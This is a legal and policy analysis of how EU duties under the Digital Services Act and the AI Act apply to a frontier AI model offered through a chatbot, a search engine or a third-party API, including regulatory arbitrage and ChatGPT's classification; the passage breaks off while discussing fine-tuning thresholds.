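# How Legal Duties for a Frontier AI Model Change with the Way It Is Offered, and the Gaps This Leaves

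## One model, three ways of offering it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A handful of companies, among them OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, train such models at great expense and offer each one in several ways, or channels. People can use a model in the developer's own chatbot, read its answers in a search engine, or use it inside another company's app. The app reaches the developer through an API (an interface that lets other companies' software send requests to a model and receive its output), so people often don't know whose model they are using.

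Safety laws treat the channels differently. Some duties fall on whoever develops a powerful model, however the model is offered. Others apply only to a certain kind of product, or only to a service with many users, and different authorities may supervise different duties. A developer can therefore owe one set of duties for its chatbot and another for the same model in a search engine, and may be able to choose the lighter set. How much this matters depends on how the channels differ.

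### Models, systems and services

A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, produced by training, which software uses to turn an input into an output. An AI system is a product built around a model, with an interface, standing instructions, filters and tools such as web search. An online service is what the public visits or signs up for, with terms of use and a countable set of users. One service can contain several AI systems. For example, Google Search is a service, the AI Overviews that Google added to it in 2024 to summarise search results are an AI system, and Gemini is the family of models behind them.

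The company that trains a model is its developer. Under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, a "provider" develops a model or a system and places it on the market, and a "deployer" uses a system professionally. A downstream provider builds its own AI system on a model, usually one that another company made. One company can hold several of these roles. When OpenAI offers ChatGPT, it is the provider of both the model and the system. A law firm whose staff draft letters with ChatGPT is a deployer, while someone who asks it for a recipe at home is neither a provider nor a deployer. Usage is looser outside the Act. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) calls the companies that customise a model "deployers", though many of them would be downstream providers under the Act.

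### Where the safeguards sit

Suppose a fifteen-year-old asks an AI model how many paracetamol tablets they can take in a day. The question is routine if they have a headache, but it may be a warning sign if they are in distress. A good answer depends on their age and what else they have written, and if they are at risk, somebody should notice and follow up.

The question passes through many layers before an answer appears. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, list nine, from the handling of the input and the user's account, through hidden instructions, settings, weights and tools, to the processing of the output. In a chat interface, the company that runs the product sets nearly all of them. Through an API, the calling company writes the instructions and can adjust many of the settings. It gets no tools unless it asks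 for them, and it receives a raw response to display as it likes. Control over the safeguards divides roughly like this:

| Safeguard | Developer's own chatbot | Search engine with the model built in | Another company's app, through the API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Developer | Developer, which may also own the search engine | Developer |
| System instructions | Developer | Search company | App company |
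| Retrieval of outside information | Developer | Search company, from its own index | App company, if it wants any |
| Input and output filters | Developer | Search company | App company, beside any checks the developer runs on API traffic |
| Age checks | Developer | Search company | App company |
| Account monitoring | Developer | Search company | App company for its users, developer for its business customers |
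| Incident records | Developer | Mostly the search company | Divided between the two |

**The developer's own chatbot.** One company controls every layer. It can shape the model itself. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, for example, reports that the model applies age-appropriate boundaries for under-18s more consistently than its predecessor. The company can also try to work out who the user is. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) describes a long-term project to predict whether a ChatGPT user is under 18.

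A different kind of safeguard operates around the model. Çetin, Stanusch and Faddoul (2025), in *From “Googling” to “Asking ChatGPT”*, distinguish "moderating behavior", which mostly means training and fine-tuning before release, from "moderating content", which means classifiers, blockers and other filters around the finished model. They found both in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5. The filters scanned prompts, outputs and calls to outside tools in real time, and a further system of automated and human review looked for accounts that broke the rules. So if the fifteen-year-old's earlier messages were alarming, the developer could in principle connect them with the question about tablets, change the answer, flag the account and record all of this.

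**A search engine with the model built in.** The same question now goes to the search company, which finds relevant web pages, gives them to the model along with its own instructions, and shows a summary near the links. Google makes both the search engine and the model. Microsoft built Copilot, the assistant in its search engine Bing, on models from OpenAI. In that kind of arrangement, the search company controls almost everything except training. It may also know less about the person, since many people search without signing in.

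A 2024 test shows how much the outer layers can affect a chatbot's answers. Before that year's European Parliament elections, AI Forensics, the non-profit where Çetin and colleagues work, put election questions to several chatbots. Gemini refused about 98% of them, Copilot about half and ChatGPT almost none. Much of the refusing happened outside the models. In the code of Copilot's web page, the researchers found a stock message in a separate "disclaimer" element where the model's answer would normally go. Copilot refused 90% of the questions in English but 28% of those in German. Three months later the English figure had dropped to about 30%, with little public explanation. A company can add or loosen a filter like this without retraining the model or involving its developer.

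**Another company's app.** Say the fifteen-year-old is using a homework app that calls OpenAI's API. The app company writes the instructions and decides whether to use a filter. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* offers customers a free moderation tool, suggests that they may prefer to build their own, and recommends "red-teaming" (attacking their own product to find its weak points). OpenAI's *Under 18 API Guidance* lists further measures for customers to take if they serve minors: content filters, monitoring with a way to escalate high-risk conversations, and age assurance where the law or the use calls for it.

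What OpenAI can see of an app's users depends on whether the app attaches a "safety identifier", a string of characters that stands for one end user, to each request. The identifier lets OpenAI block that one person, when it might otherwise have to block the whole customer. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes identifiers as "recommended but not required". *How to Incorporate a Safety Identifier*, also from OpenAI, asks apps to scramble the username or email address before sending it as the identifier, so that OpenAI receives no identifying information. This is sensible for privacy, but it means that OpenAI might notice a run of worrying messages from one user of a homework app without knowing that the user is fifteen. Only the app company can connect the string to a person, which is why OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* tells customers to tie every upload to a user. OpenAI likewise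 tells customers to keep their own audit logs for agents that take sensitive cybersecurity actions.

The model keeps what it learned in training however it is offered. But a boundary for minors can only help if the app passes on the user's age or the conversation reveals it. The rest of the chatbot's behaviour does not automatically carry over either. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) found that ChatGPT-4o referred users to outside help 40 times more often in the chat interface than through the API.

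### Who is able to carry out a duty

*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) assigns each task according to who has the information, capability or opportunity to act, which is one reasonable way to divide the work.

Some duties go to the developer in every channel. Testing for dangerous capabilities requires direct access to the model, which an app company doesn't have, and it usually doesn't have the staff either. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds that it is more efficient and reliable for the developer to stop a model from reproducing sensitive training data than for every company downstream to build an overlapping safeguard.

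Other duties require contact with the user. Whoever runs the interface can check ages, show a warning or display a helpline number, but a developer behind an API mostly cannot. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one anonymous respondent argued that the deployer should be primarily responsible for privacy because it chooses the supplier and the terms, and decides what data to send and how long to keep it. In the respondent's words, "responsibility should track control over exposure". This is one expert's view about privacy. The argument also applies well to age checks, but much less well to dangerous capabilities, where the deployer controls very little.

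Incident reporting fits neither pattern. Developers know how their models tend to fail but not how customers use them, while the companies that adapt a model are often smaller and less expert, as *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* points out. Nobody has complete information. If the homework app gave the fifteen-year-old a harmful answer, the app company might hear about it from a parent but could not easily tell whether the fault lay in the model or in its own instructions. OpenAI could investigate the model but might never learn that anyone was hurt. A reporting duty on the developer alone would therefore work tolerably for the chatbot but poorly for the API, unless a contract or a second rule required the app company to pass the information on.

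### What a rule can attach to

Lawmakers can attach a duty to the model, to the service or to the company.

A model-level duty arises from developing or supplying a model, whatever product it ends up in. For example, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models includes duties that apply "irrespective of whether a Signatory vertically integrates the model" into its own systems or supplies it to others under a contract (quoted in *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI*, 2026). A deployment-level duty arises from offering or operating a particular product or service, so the chatbot, the search engine and the homework app can each have their own. A duty on the company covers the whole organisation. An obligation to publish a safety policy or protect whistleblowers could take this form.

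Each kind of duty needs a trigger, and four are common.

- **Training computation**, which engineers count in floating-point operations, or FLOP. The developer can estimate it before release, and it is the same in every channel. It gives no information about how many people use the model or for what.
- **User numbers.** These reflect reach, but they exist only after launch, and someone has to decide what counts as one service. Does a person who reads an AI summary in a search engine count as a user of the chatbot with the same name? Does someone who uses the homework app, whom the developer may be unable to identify?
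- **Revenue.** This is a rough measure of whether a company can afford to comply. It raises the question of which companies in a corporate group to count together.
- **Purpose**, such as giving medical advice or acting as a companion. An app company usually has a definite purpose. The developer of a general-purpose model can leave the purpose open.

A law can combine triggers, for example by covering only companies with high revenue that have also trained a model with more than a certain amount of computation.

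### Regulatory arbitrage

If duties differ by channel, a company has a reason to choose its channel with the law in mind. This is usually called regulatory arbitrage, and the standard account is a 2010 article of that title by Victor Fleischer, then a law professor at the University of Colorado. Fleischer defined it as manipulating the structure of a deal to exploit "a gap between the economic substance of a transaction and its regulatory treatment" (quoted in Pollman, *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits*, 2019). In his abstract, reprinted in TaxProf Blog's *Fleischer: Regulatory Arbitrage* (2010), he adds that the restructuring must not unduly alter the underlying economics. His example is a company that would be better governed under Delaware law but incorporates in Bermuda to save tax, without changing its business.

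That example crosses a border, but arbitrage can also exploit the difference between two legal categories within one country. This kind is more relevant to a model offered through three channels. Pollman mentions Pandora, an internet radio company that bought a broadcast station to fall into a different category and pay lower music royalties.

Arbitrage differs from breaking the law. A developer that gives a regulator false user numbers is breaking the law, but one that splits a service in two to keep each part below a threshold may be complying with every word of it. Fleischer called arbitrage a "perfectly legal planning technique". Partnoy (2019), in *The Law of Two Prices*, argues that scholars should drop the phrase, because companies differ in how lawful they think their schemes are, and some go ahead mainly because they expect weak enforcement. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and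 Venkatasubramanian, 2025) explores this grey zone for the AI Act under the name "avoision".

Arbitrage also differs from ordinary compliance choices. A developer that closes its companion chatbot to minors to avoid building the protections the law requires for them is not engaged in arbitrage, because it gives up the activity the duty covers. A developer that sells API access because businesses want to buy it is not engaged in arbitrage either, even if the API carries fewer duties. A mismatch between two laws is also not necessarily a problem in itself, as *Exploiting Regulatory Inconsistencies* (Cauble, 2017) concludes in discussing financial instruments that count as debt for tax purposes and as equity under bank capital rules.

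With AI, it is hard to decide whether the substance has stayed the same. Wang and colleagues found that answers through the API were on average 3.4 percentage points more accurate than answers in the matching chat interface, though they could not confirm that both ran on identical weights. A developer could use results like this to argue that its API is a different product, not the old one relabelled, and sometimes that will be true. The argument would be much weaker for a company that moved a chatbot out of its search engine into a separate app, with the same login and the same answers, so that the chatbot's users no longer counted towards the search engine's total.

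Competition will not remove such gaps. In ordinary financial arbitrage, traders buy the cheaper version of an asset and sell the more expensive one until the prices meet. Partnoy argues that regulatory costs do not converge this way. If rules on bank capital add $1 to the cost of holding a $100 share but only 50 cents to the cost of holding an equivalent derivative, the bank's total costs stay at $101 and $100.50 until the rules change.

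Still, there are limits on how far companies will go to avoid legal duties. In *Technology Firms and the Limits on Regulatory Arbitrage* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019), Pollman repeats Fleischer's list of legal, professional, ethical and political constraints, along with transaction costs. Pollman adds public disapproval and notes that laws and resources come in bundles. For example, a company that removes its chatbot from its search engine to avoid a duty also loses the visitors that the search engine was sending to the chatbot.

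## 2022 to early 2026: the Digital Services Act and whether a chatbot is a search engine

The oldest of the laws that now bear on frontier models is the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA. It was signed on 19 October 2022, about six weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and its drafters had search engines, marketplaces and social networks in mind. It imposes deployment-level duties, which depend on what a service does and how many people in the EU use it. There is therefore little dispute that the DSA covers a model inside Google Search, but whether it also covers the same model in a standalone chatbot was disputed for about three years.

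### Which services the DSA covers

The DSA applies only to "intermediary services" (Article 2(2)), and Article 3(g) lists three kinds. A "mere conduit" transmits information that a user supplies, or gives access to a network, as a broadband company does. A "caching" service keeps temporary copies of such information to speed up transmission. A "hosting" service stores information that a user provides, at the user's request, as cloud storage does.

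The heaviest duties apply to two further categories, online platforms and online search engines. An online platform is a hosting service that also makes what it stores available to the public at the user's request, such as a social network or a marketplace. Article 3(j) defines an online search engine as an intermediary service that lets people search "in principle, all websites", or all those in one language, by entering a query on any subject, and that returns results "in any format".

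Platforms are clearly a type of hosting service, but it is less clear where search engines fit. Article 3(j) treats them as intermediaries, yet Article 3(g) doesn't include them in its list of the three kinds of intermediary service. Recital 28 (recitals are the explanatory paragraphs before the articles) adds only that search engines can benefit from the liability exemptions if they qualify as one of those kinds. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) reports that the Council, where national governments sit, had wanted to list search engines separately and give them the same protection as caching services, but the final text left this out. The omission caused little trouble while everybody could recognise a search engine, but it matters a good deal for ChatGPT.

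### Forty-five million users

The strictest tier of duties applies to very large online platforms (VLOPs) and very large online search engines (VLOSEs). Article 33 sets the threshold at an average of 45 million monthly active users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. A service that reaches the threshold takes on these duties only if the European Commission, the EU's executive, designates it. The duties begin four months after the Commission notifies the company, and the designation ends if the service stays below the threshold for a full year.

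The figure normally comes from the company, because Article 24(2) requires platforms and search engines to publish their user numbers. Amazon, for example, announced on 17 February 2023 that its store had more than 45 million EU users, and the Commission sent its preliminary findings five days later (*Amazon EU Sarl v Commission*, 2025, which rejected Amazon's challenge). The Commission may also rely on any other information it has, and a company can be designated even if it doesn't publish a figure.

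Under Article 3(q), a person counts as a user of a search engine after submitting a query and being "exposed to information indexed and presented on its online interface". The person needs no account and need not click on anything. Under recital 77, companies count users separately for each service, and a person who uses both the website and the app of one service should, where possible, count only once. A company therefore gains nothing by spreading one search engine over two web addresses, but it might gain by splitting the search engine into two services. The definitions contain no test for telling these cases apart.

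This wording also seems to leave out most people who reach a model through an API. A child using the homework app sees the answer on the app's interface, so the child does not add to the developer's total. The child would instead count as a user of the app, but only if the app is an intermediary service.

### What a designated service must do

Article 34 requires the company to assess "systemic risks" at least once a year, and also before it launches any function likely to have a critical impact on them. In the DSA, the phrase means risks in the EU that arise from the design, functioning or use of a very large service. (The AI Act uses it for the dangers of the most capable models.) There are four groups:

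- the spread of illegal content through the service
- harm to fundamental rights, including privacy, free expression, media pluralism, non-discrimination, children's rights and consumer protection
- harm to civic discourse, elections and public security
- harm relating to gender-based violence, public health and minors, and serious harm to a person's physical or mental well-being.

The fifteen-year-old's question about paracetamol would belong in the last group. Under Article 35, the company must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks it has found. The article's examples include changing the interface, testing algorithms, verifying ages and offering parental controls, most of which only the company running the product can do.

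The DSA provides for outside scrutiny of the company. Article 37 requires it to pay for an independent audit every year. If the auditor's opinion is anything less than "positive", the company has a month to set out what it will change, and it must justify any decision not to follow a recommendation. Article 40 lets approved researchers request data to study systemic risks. The company can object that disclosure would endanger trade secrets or security, but it must then propose another way of providing the data. It is unclear how far the researchers' right to data would extend for a chatbot. *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI’s ChatGPT Under the DSA* (Jahangir, 2025) cites Natali Helberger, a professor of information law in Amsterdam, who raises the possibility that the right could cover training data or even model weights.

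Under Article 74, the Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaching these duties, and up to 1% for supplying incorrect or misleading information. The duty to assess new functions in advance may matter as much to an AI developer as the fines. Laureline Lemoine, of the law firm and consultancy AWO, told Jahangir that companies that don't plan for these assessments may release new features more slowly in Europe.

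### A law about other people's content

The DSA keeps two rules from the EU's e-commerce directive of 2000. A company that only stores what its users post is not liable for illegal posts unless it knows about them and fails to act quickly, and governments can't require it to monitor everything. Marco Bassini and Andrea Palumbo explain in Verfassungsblog's *Beyond Intermediaries* (2026) that the justification is that intermediaries, unlike publishers, lack editorial control.

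A chatbot's user supplies a prompt, and the model writes the answer. Under Recital 18 of the Act, the liability exemptions do not cover information that the provider supplies itself, so OpenAI could probably not rely on them for what ChatGPT writes. Article 3(t) defines "content moderation" as action against content that users have provided, so a filter blocking the model's own answer is not, strictly, content moderation. The procedure for reporting illegal content is designed for posts that stay online until somebody removes them, but a chatbot's answer may appear in only one private conversation, and the next person to ask may get a different one.

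João Pedro Quintais, a law professor at the University of Amsterdam, describes ChatGPT as part search engine, part platform and part something closer to a publisher of its own content. The Next Web points out that no category in the DSA covers this last role.

The risk duties fit a chatbot much better. Article 34 covers risks from the design and functioning of a service, including the algorithms that produce a chatbot's answers. The definition of "illegal content" doesn't depend on who wrote the content, and Article 35 mentions labels for "generated or manipulated" images, audio and video. OpenAI could assess ChatGPT's effect on elections or on minors, and an auditor could check the assessment, without treating the answers as written by users. The main obstacle is that these duties apply only if the service is an intermediary.

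### The 2024 requests to Bing and Google

The Commission did not have to settle this question for AI features inside search engines that it had already designated. On 14 March 2024 it asked Google Search and Microsoft's Bing, both designated in April 2023, and six large platforms how they were dealing with the risks of generative AI. Its questions covered "hallucinations" (false information that a model presents as fact), the viral spread of deepfakes and automated manipulation that could mislead voters. *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2025) notes that the Commission's election guidelines from the same spring treat both the creation and the dissemination of AI-generated content as sources of systemic risk for designated services.

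Microsoft's reply did not satisfy the Commission. On 17 May 2024 the Commission said it suspected Bing of breaching the DSA and sent it a legally binding request for internal documents and data about two features, Copilot in Bing and Image Creator by Designer. Microsoft had until 27 May to answer or risk a fine. By early 2026 the Commission had announced neither formal proceedings nor a fine against Bing or Google over such features.

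The requests therefore produced no ruling on what the DSA requires of an AI search feature, but they do show the Commission's working assumption that a search engine's duties cover its generative features. In October 2025 the Commission told Jahangir that a large language model could be in scope if a company integrated it into a designated service. ChatGPT, however, had its own website and app, and the Commission had not designated it.

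### Is a chatbot a hosting service?

Hacker and colleagues (2023) argued in *Regulating ChatGPT and other large generative AI models* that a generative AI model is not a hosting service. They accept that users request information from a model but deny that users provide it, since the model produces the text (quoted in Lorente and Gardhouse). They also point to a 2011 judgment on eBay, in which the EU's Court of Justice held that a host can lose its liability protection by giving up its neutral position, for instance by promoting its users' offers. A service that writes the content itself goes considerably further than one that promotes its users' content.

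*Is it a Platform?* (Botero Arcila, 2023) reached a more flexible conclusion. Search engines don't fit neatly into any of the three kinds of intermediary either, but they could count as hosts in a broader sense that the Court had accepted for Google's advertising service. ChatGPT likewise stores queries and user information on its servers. According to the Berkman Klein Center's 2023 summary of the article, Botero Arcila also had a practical reason: many of the risks concern the "information ecosystem", so Europe should start with the content moderation law it already has.

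Lorente and Gardhouse, of the think tank The Future Society, answer Hacker and colleagues by distinguishing a chatbot's prompts from its answers. They concede that the answers are not hosted content. But users provide the prompts, and ChatGPT stores them so that users can return to old conversations. Lorente and Gardhouse regard this as an implicit request for storage, and note that the DSA requires a "direct request" only for dissemination to the public.

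This reading is plausible but generous, because the same reasoning would make a host of any website that stores what its customers type. It also brings ChatGPT into the DSA because of the prompts, while nearly all the dangers that Lorente and Gardhouse describe (instructions for building weapons, bad medical advice, encouragement of a user's delusions) come from the answers. The best reply to this second objection is that once a service is inside the Act and the Commission has designated it, Article 34 applies to the design of the whole service, not just to the part that qualified it.

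Joan Barata, a visiting law professor in Porto, told Jahangir that ChatGPT did not seem to fit any of the three kinds of intermediary, and that much depended on this first classification. But if a search engine must first prove that it is a conduit, a cache or a host, Google Search would also have trouble qualifying, and nobody seriously proposes to release it from the DSA. If Article 3(j) alone makes a search engine an intermediary, the argument about hosting is irrelevant, and the question is whether a chatbot performs searches.

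### Chat with and without web access

Since October 2024, ChatGPT has been able to search the web through outside search providers and link to its sources in its answers. The case for treating this as a search engine is strong. Users can enter queries on any subject, and the definition's phrase "any format" is broad enough to cover a written summary. Some websites block ChatGPT, but Lorente and Gardhouse observe that Google doesn't index everything either, and the words "in principle" in the definition allow for gaps.

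The EU's lawmakers strengthened the case in 2024, when they adopted the AI Act. Its recital 119 calls for a technology-neutral reading of the DSA, under which AI systems may provide online search engines to the extent that a system such as a chatbot "performs searches of, in principle, all websites", adds the results to its existing knowledge and generates a single answer from several sources. That is a fair description of ChatGPT search. Recitals are not binding, and this one belongs to a later law, but it partly answers the objection in Il Sole 24 Ore's *The EU’s move* that generative AI was not yet important when the EU defined search engines in 2022.

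Barata would distinguish tools that help people search from those that deliver elaborated answers, even when the answers start from a search. That line is hard to draw now that Google and Bing put written summaries above their links. Jacob Schaal, Maximilian Lenner and Tunmise Akinyemi argue in *Searching for Answers* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) that the service's function should decide the matter. They cite the Commission's December 2025 decision to fine the social network X €120 million, which took a "functional approach" to the word "provider". The decision is a modest precedent because it concerned which company was responsible, not what kind of service it ran.

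Their economic argument is legally weaker, because designation under Article 33 depends only on the type of service and how many people use it. They cite publishers' expectation that search traffic will fall by 43% over three years, and treat such losses as evidence of a systemic risk that supports designation. But the company assesses such risks after its service is designated.

Chat without web access is a much harder case, because the model answers from what it learned in training and visits no websites. Lorente and Gardhouse would still count it as a search engine. In their view, training compresses much of the internet into the model's parameters, and answering a question from those parameters does roughly the same job as looking it up in an index. They cite research by Hernandez and colleagues (2024), who found that for many factual relations, a model's retrieval of the answer can be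 approximated by a simple linear transformation of its internal representations. They argue that excluding such a service because of its technical design would put form over substance.

The research describes how a model recalls facts, but Article 3(j) requires a search of websites. An encyclopaedia also answers questions on almost any subject, and it isn't a search engine. Recital 119 counts against Lorente and Gardhouse's reading, because the words "to the extent that" limit its example to chatbots that perform searches. Their reading would also extend far beyond ChatGPT. Even the homework app, which calls a model through the API without a search tool, would arguably be a search engine.

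In a blog post for the London School of Economics, Lemoine and her AWO colleague Mathias Vermeulen instead ask in which circumstances a generative AI product falls under the DSA, which is a more useful question than whether generative AI does. The DSA regulates services, so the same model can be covered in one product but not in another. They had also written a long paper on the subject, which they describe in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) as an exploration of different options for bringing ChatGPT under the Act.

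### Custom GPTs

Lorente and Gardhouse also claim that ChatGPT is partly a platform. They rely on custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that paying users can set up with their own instructions and files. The creator can list a custom GPT publicly, and any registered user can then find and use it. This looks like ordinary user-generated content, since one person provides the material, OpenAI stores it and the public can access it.

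Ordinary chats are different, because only the user sees them. A user can share a conversation through a link, but Lorente and Gardhouse don't think this amounts to dissemination to the public as long as ChatGPT has no public gallery or search function for shared chats. *Communication Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes more broadly that most generative AI products will be neither VLOPs nor VLOSEs, because they typically don't disseminate information publicly as platforms do. This argument is sound for platforms but not for search engines, because the definition of a search engine doesn't require public dissemination.

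Even custom GPTs may be exempt. Article 3(i) excludes public dissemination that is only a minor feature of another service, if the feature cannot technically work without that service and the company has not added it to get around the Act. Recital 13 gives the comments section of an online newspaper as an example. Lorente and Gardhouse quote the definition without this exception. Custom GPTs plainly cannot work without ChatGPT, so the outcome would depend on whether they are a minor part of it. OpenAI has not published the EU user figures that might help to answer this.

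The missing figures also matter for the threshold. Under Article 3(p), a platform's active users are those who ask it to host information or who see information it hosts and disseminates. Lorente and Gardhouse suggest that if ChatGPT is a platform, everyone who submits a prompt should count. But under recital 15, each set of rules applies only to the services within its scope. If only the custom GPTs make ChatGPT a platform, only the people who create or use them should count towards the 45 million threshold.

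### Who counts as a user of chatbot search

OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature averaged 120.4 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to the end of September 2025, more than two and a half times the threshold. Lorente and Gardhouse would instead count every ChatGPT user, because the feature is open to all of them and the model triggers it automatically.

Article 3(q) doesn't obviously support this. A person who asks only for help with a poem, and gets it without a web search, has not seen any "indexed" information. There may be few such people, though. Lorente and Gardhouse write that ChatGPT searches the web for 46% of queries. If each query had that chance independently of the others, someone who sent five in a month would have a 95% chance of triggering at least one search. But the 46% figure needs a better source, because they cite a Forbes column on company culture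 whose web address is dated August 2023, more than a year before ChatGPT search existed.

The choice between the two methods makes no difference for ChatGPT, because its search users alone put it far past the threshold. But it could determine whether a smaller rival is a VLOSE. For example, a chatbot with 60 million monthly users in the EU, 40 million of whom see web search results, would be a VLOSE if all users count but not if only those 40 million do. Counting only search users also gives the developer a reason to make the model search less often, which could keep the service under the threshold but make its answers less reliable.

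The Commission can set a counting method in a further legal act. Its report on how the DSA fits with other EU laws supported the 45 million threshold and recommended studying how to bring AI systems into the Act's scope, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission could envisage a far-reaching simplification of digital legislative framework*. In October 2025 a spokesperson said the Commission was still assessing OpenAI's figure, and ten months later the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine.

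## 2024 to 2025: the AI Act places duties on the model

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in June 2024, attaches its main safety duties to the model, so it largely avoids the question of whether a chatbot is a search engine. A developer that supplies a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model in the EU owes these duties whether people reach the model through a chatbot, a search engine or an API. User numbers matter little, and a developer can owe some of the strictest duties before anyone has used its model. The DSA, by contrast, keeps a service with a million EU users out of its strictest tier, however powerful the model inside it.

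The model rules took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to make models that were on the market before the rules took effect comply. The Act also has separate rules for AI systems, but these require much less for an ordinary chatbot.

### Duties for every general-purpose model

Article 3(63) defines a GPAI model as one that "displays significant generality", can perform a wide range of tasks "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market", and can be built into many kinds of product. The definition sets no numerical threshold, but under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. This test is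 only indicative. For example, a model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose, even if its training took 10^24 FLOP. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

Article 53 requires the provider of every GPAI model to:

- document the model, including its training and testing, and give the documentation to the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises these models) on request
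- give downstream providers the information they need to understand the model's capabilities and limits and to meet their own legal duties
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes respecting rights holders who have opted out
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content.

Under Article 54, a provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it.

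For a model sold through an API, the duty to inform downstream providers matters most. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer must tell them about the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, technical requirements and training data without being asked. The company behind the homework app should learn from this what the model does badly, and it can complain to the AI Office if the developer tells it too little. But Article 53 does not require the developer to make the model suitable for fifteen-year-olds, or the app company to act on the information it receives.

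Developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights public, need not prepare the two sets of documentation or appoint a representative, but they still need the copyright policy and the training summary. Under the Commission's reading, a licence does not qualify if it forbids commercial use or requires companies with a very large number of users to ask for separate permission. The exemption does not apply to models in the Act's top tier.

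### Models with systemic risk

The top tier is GPAI models with systemic risk. Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact ..." of GPAI models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", from the model into the products companies build on it. The DSA uses the same term for risks from a very large service, and the difference in meaning matters when one model falls under both laws.

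High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as the best models improve. Under Article 51(2), a model is presumed to have them if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can adjust this threshold as technology changes. It can also decide to put a model below the threshold into the tier, under criteria in Annex XIII that include the number of business users and end users, so a model's reach can have a small effect on its classification.

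Under the guidelines, a developer should estimate the total before its main training run starts. If the estimate is above the threshold, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks. It may argue that its model is an exception and doesn't belong in the tier, but it must supply the evidence, and the duties apply while the Commission decides. The Commission will not accept the argument that safeguards have made a model harmless. This is sensible, because a developer could otherwise leave the tier by pointing to the filters in its own chatbot, which do not necessarily protect people who use the model through the API.

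The computation count is cumulative. It includes pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic training data, even data the developer later discards. It leaves out safety testing and failed experiments. In distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger "parent" model, it also leaves out the computation that went into the parent.

Distillation may leave a gap. Suppose a developer trains a large model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, spends 1 × 10^24 generating examples with it, and uses 7 × 10^24 to train a small model on those examples. The small model's total is 8 × 10^24, just below the threshold, although it may be nearly as capable as the large one. The Commission could still place the small model in the tier, because the legal test is capability and a model can meet it without the presumption. The guidelines also treat everything a developer does after a large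 pre-training run as further work on the same model, so the Commission might regard the small model as a stage of the large one. Either way, the Commission would have to know about the small model, and the duty to notify would not clearly apply to it.

### What the top tier adds

Article 55 requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (red-teaming). The provider must assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, including risks that stem from the model's use. It must record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. It must also protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and attack.

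These duties last for the model's whole life. In the Commission's view, that life starts with the large pre-training run and includes every later version the same developer makes from it. This broad reading mostly makes evasion harder, because a developer can't escape the duties by renaming an updated model. But the guidelines also extend the 2027 deadline to the entire life of any model that was on the market before August 2025, so a developer could keep improving a model from an old pre-training run and claim the later deadline for each new version. This gap is probably small, since developers at the frontier have good reason to start new runs, and it closes in August 2027.

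### When a model is on the EU market

A provider places a model on the market when it first supplies it for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. Recital 97 of the Act lists software libraries, APIs, downloads and physical copies as ways of doing this. The guidelines add a chatbot on a website, a mobile app in an app store, a cloud service and a copy on a customer's own servers. Internal use also counts if it is essential to a product or service for others, or if it affects people's rights in the EU.

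A developer therefore cannot avoid the model duties by keeping its model inside its own products. Under recital 97, the model rules "continue to apply in addition to those for AI systems" when a company builds its own model into its own system. OpenAI would owe the Article 55 duties for a frontier model that it offered only in ChatGPT, as would Google for one that it used only in Search.

When another company builds the product, the guidelines divide responsibility as follows:

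| Arrangement | Provider of the model | Provider of the system |
|---|---|---|
| The developer supplies the model to an app company in the EU | Developer | App company |
| The developer supplies the model outside the EU, and the app company brings its app into the EU | Developer | App company |
| The same, but the developer has clearly excluded the EU | App company | App company |

The exclusion must be clear and unequivocal, and cover products meant for the EU. Suppose the homework app belongs to a Canadian company, which buys API access from an American developer whose terms forbid any use in the EU. If the Canadian company launches in Ireland anyway, it becomes the provider of a frontier model. It would have to summarise the model's training data and protect its weights without having access to either.

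The company could not comply. The rule may still deter a well-advised company from entering Ireland, but a company that enters anyway takes on duties it can't carry out. The guidelines also don't discuss a developer that excludes the EU on paper but keeps serving a customer it knows operates there. The Commission could reasonably argue that such an exclusion is not unequivocal.

### When a company that modifies a model becomes its provider

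Many app companies change only the instructions and filters around a model. Some also fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own data. Under the guidelines, a company that fine-tunes a model becomes the provider of the modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold is a modification that takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

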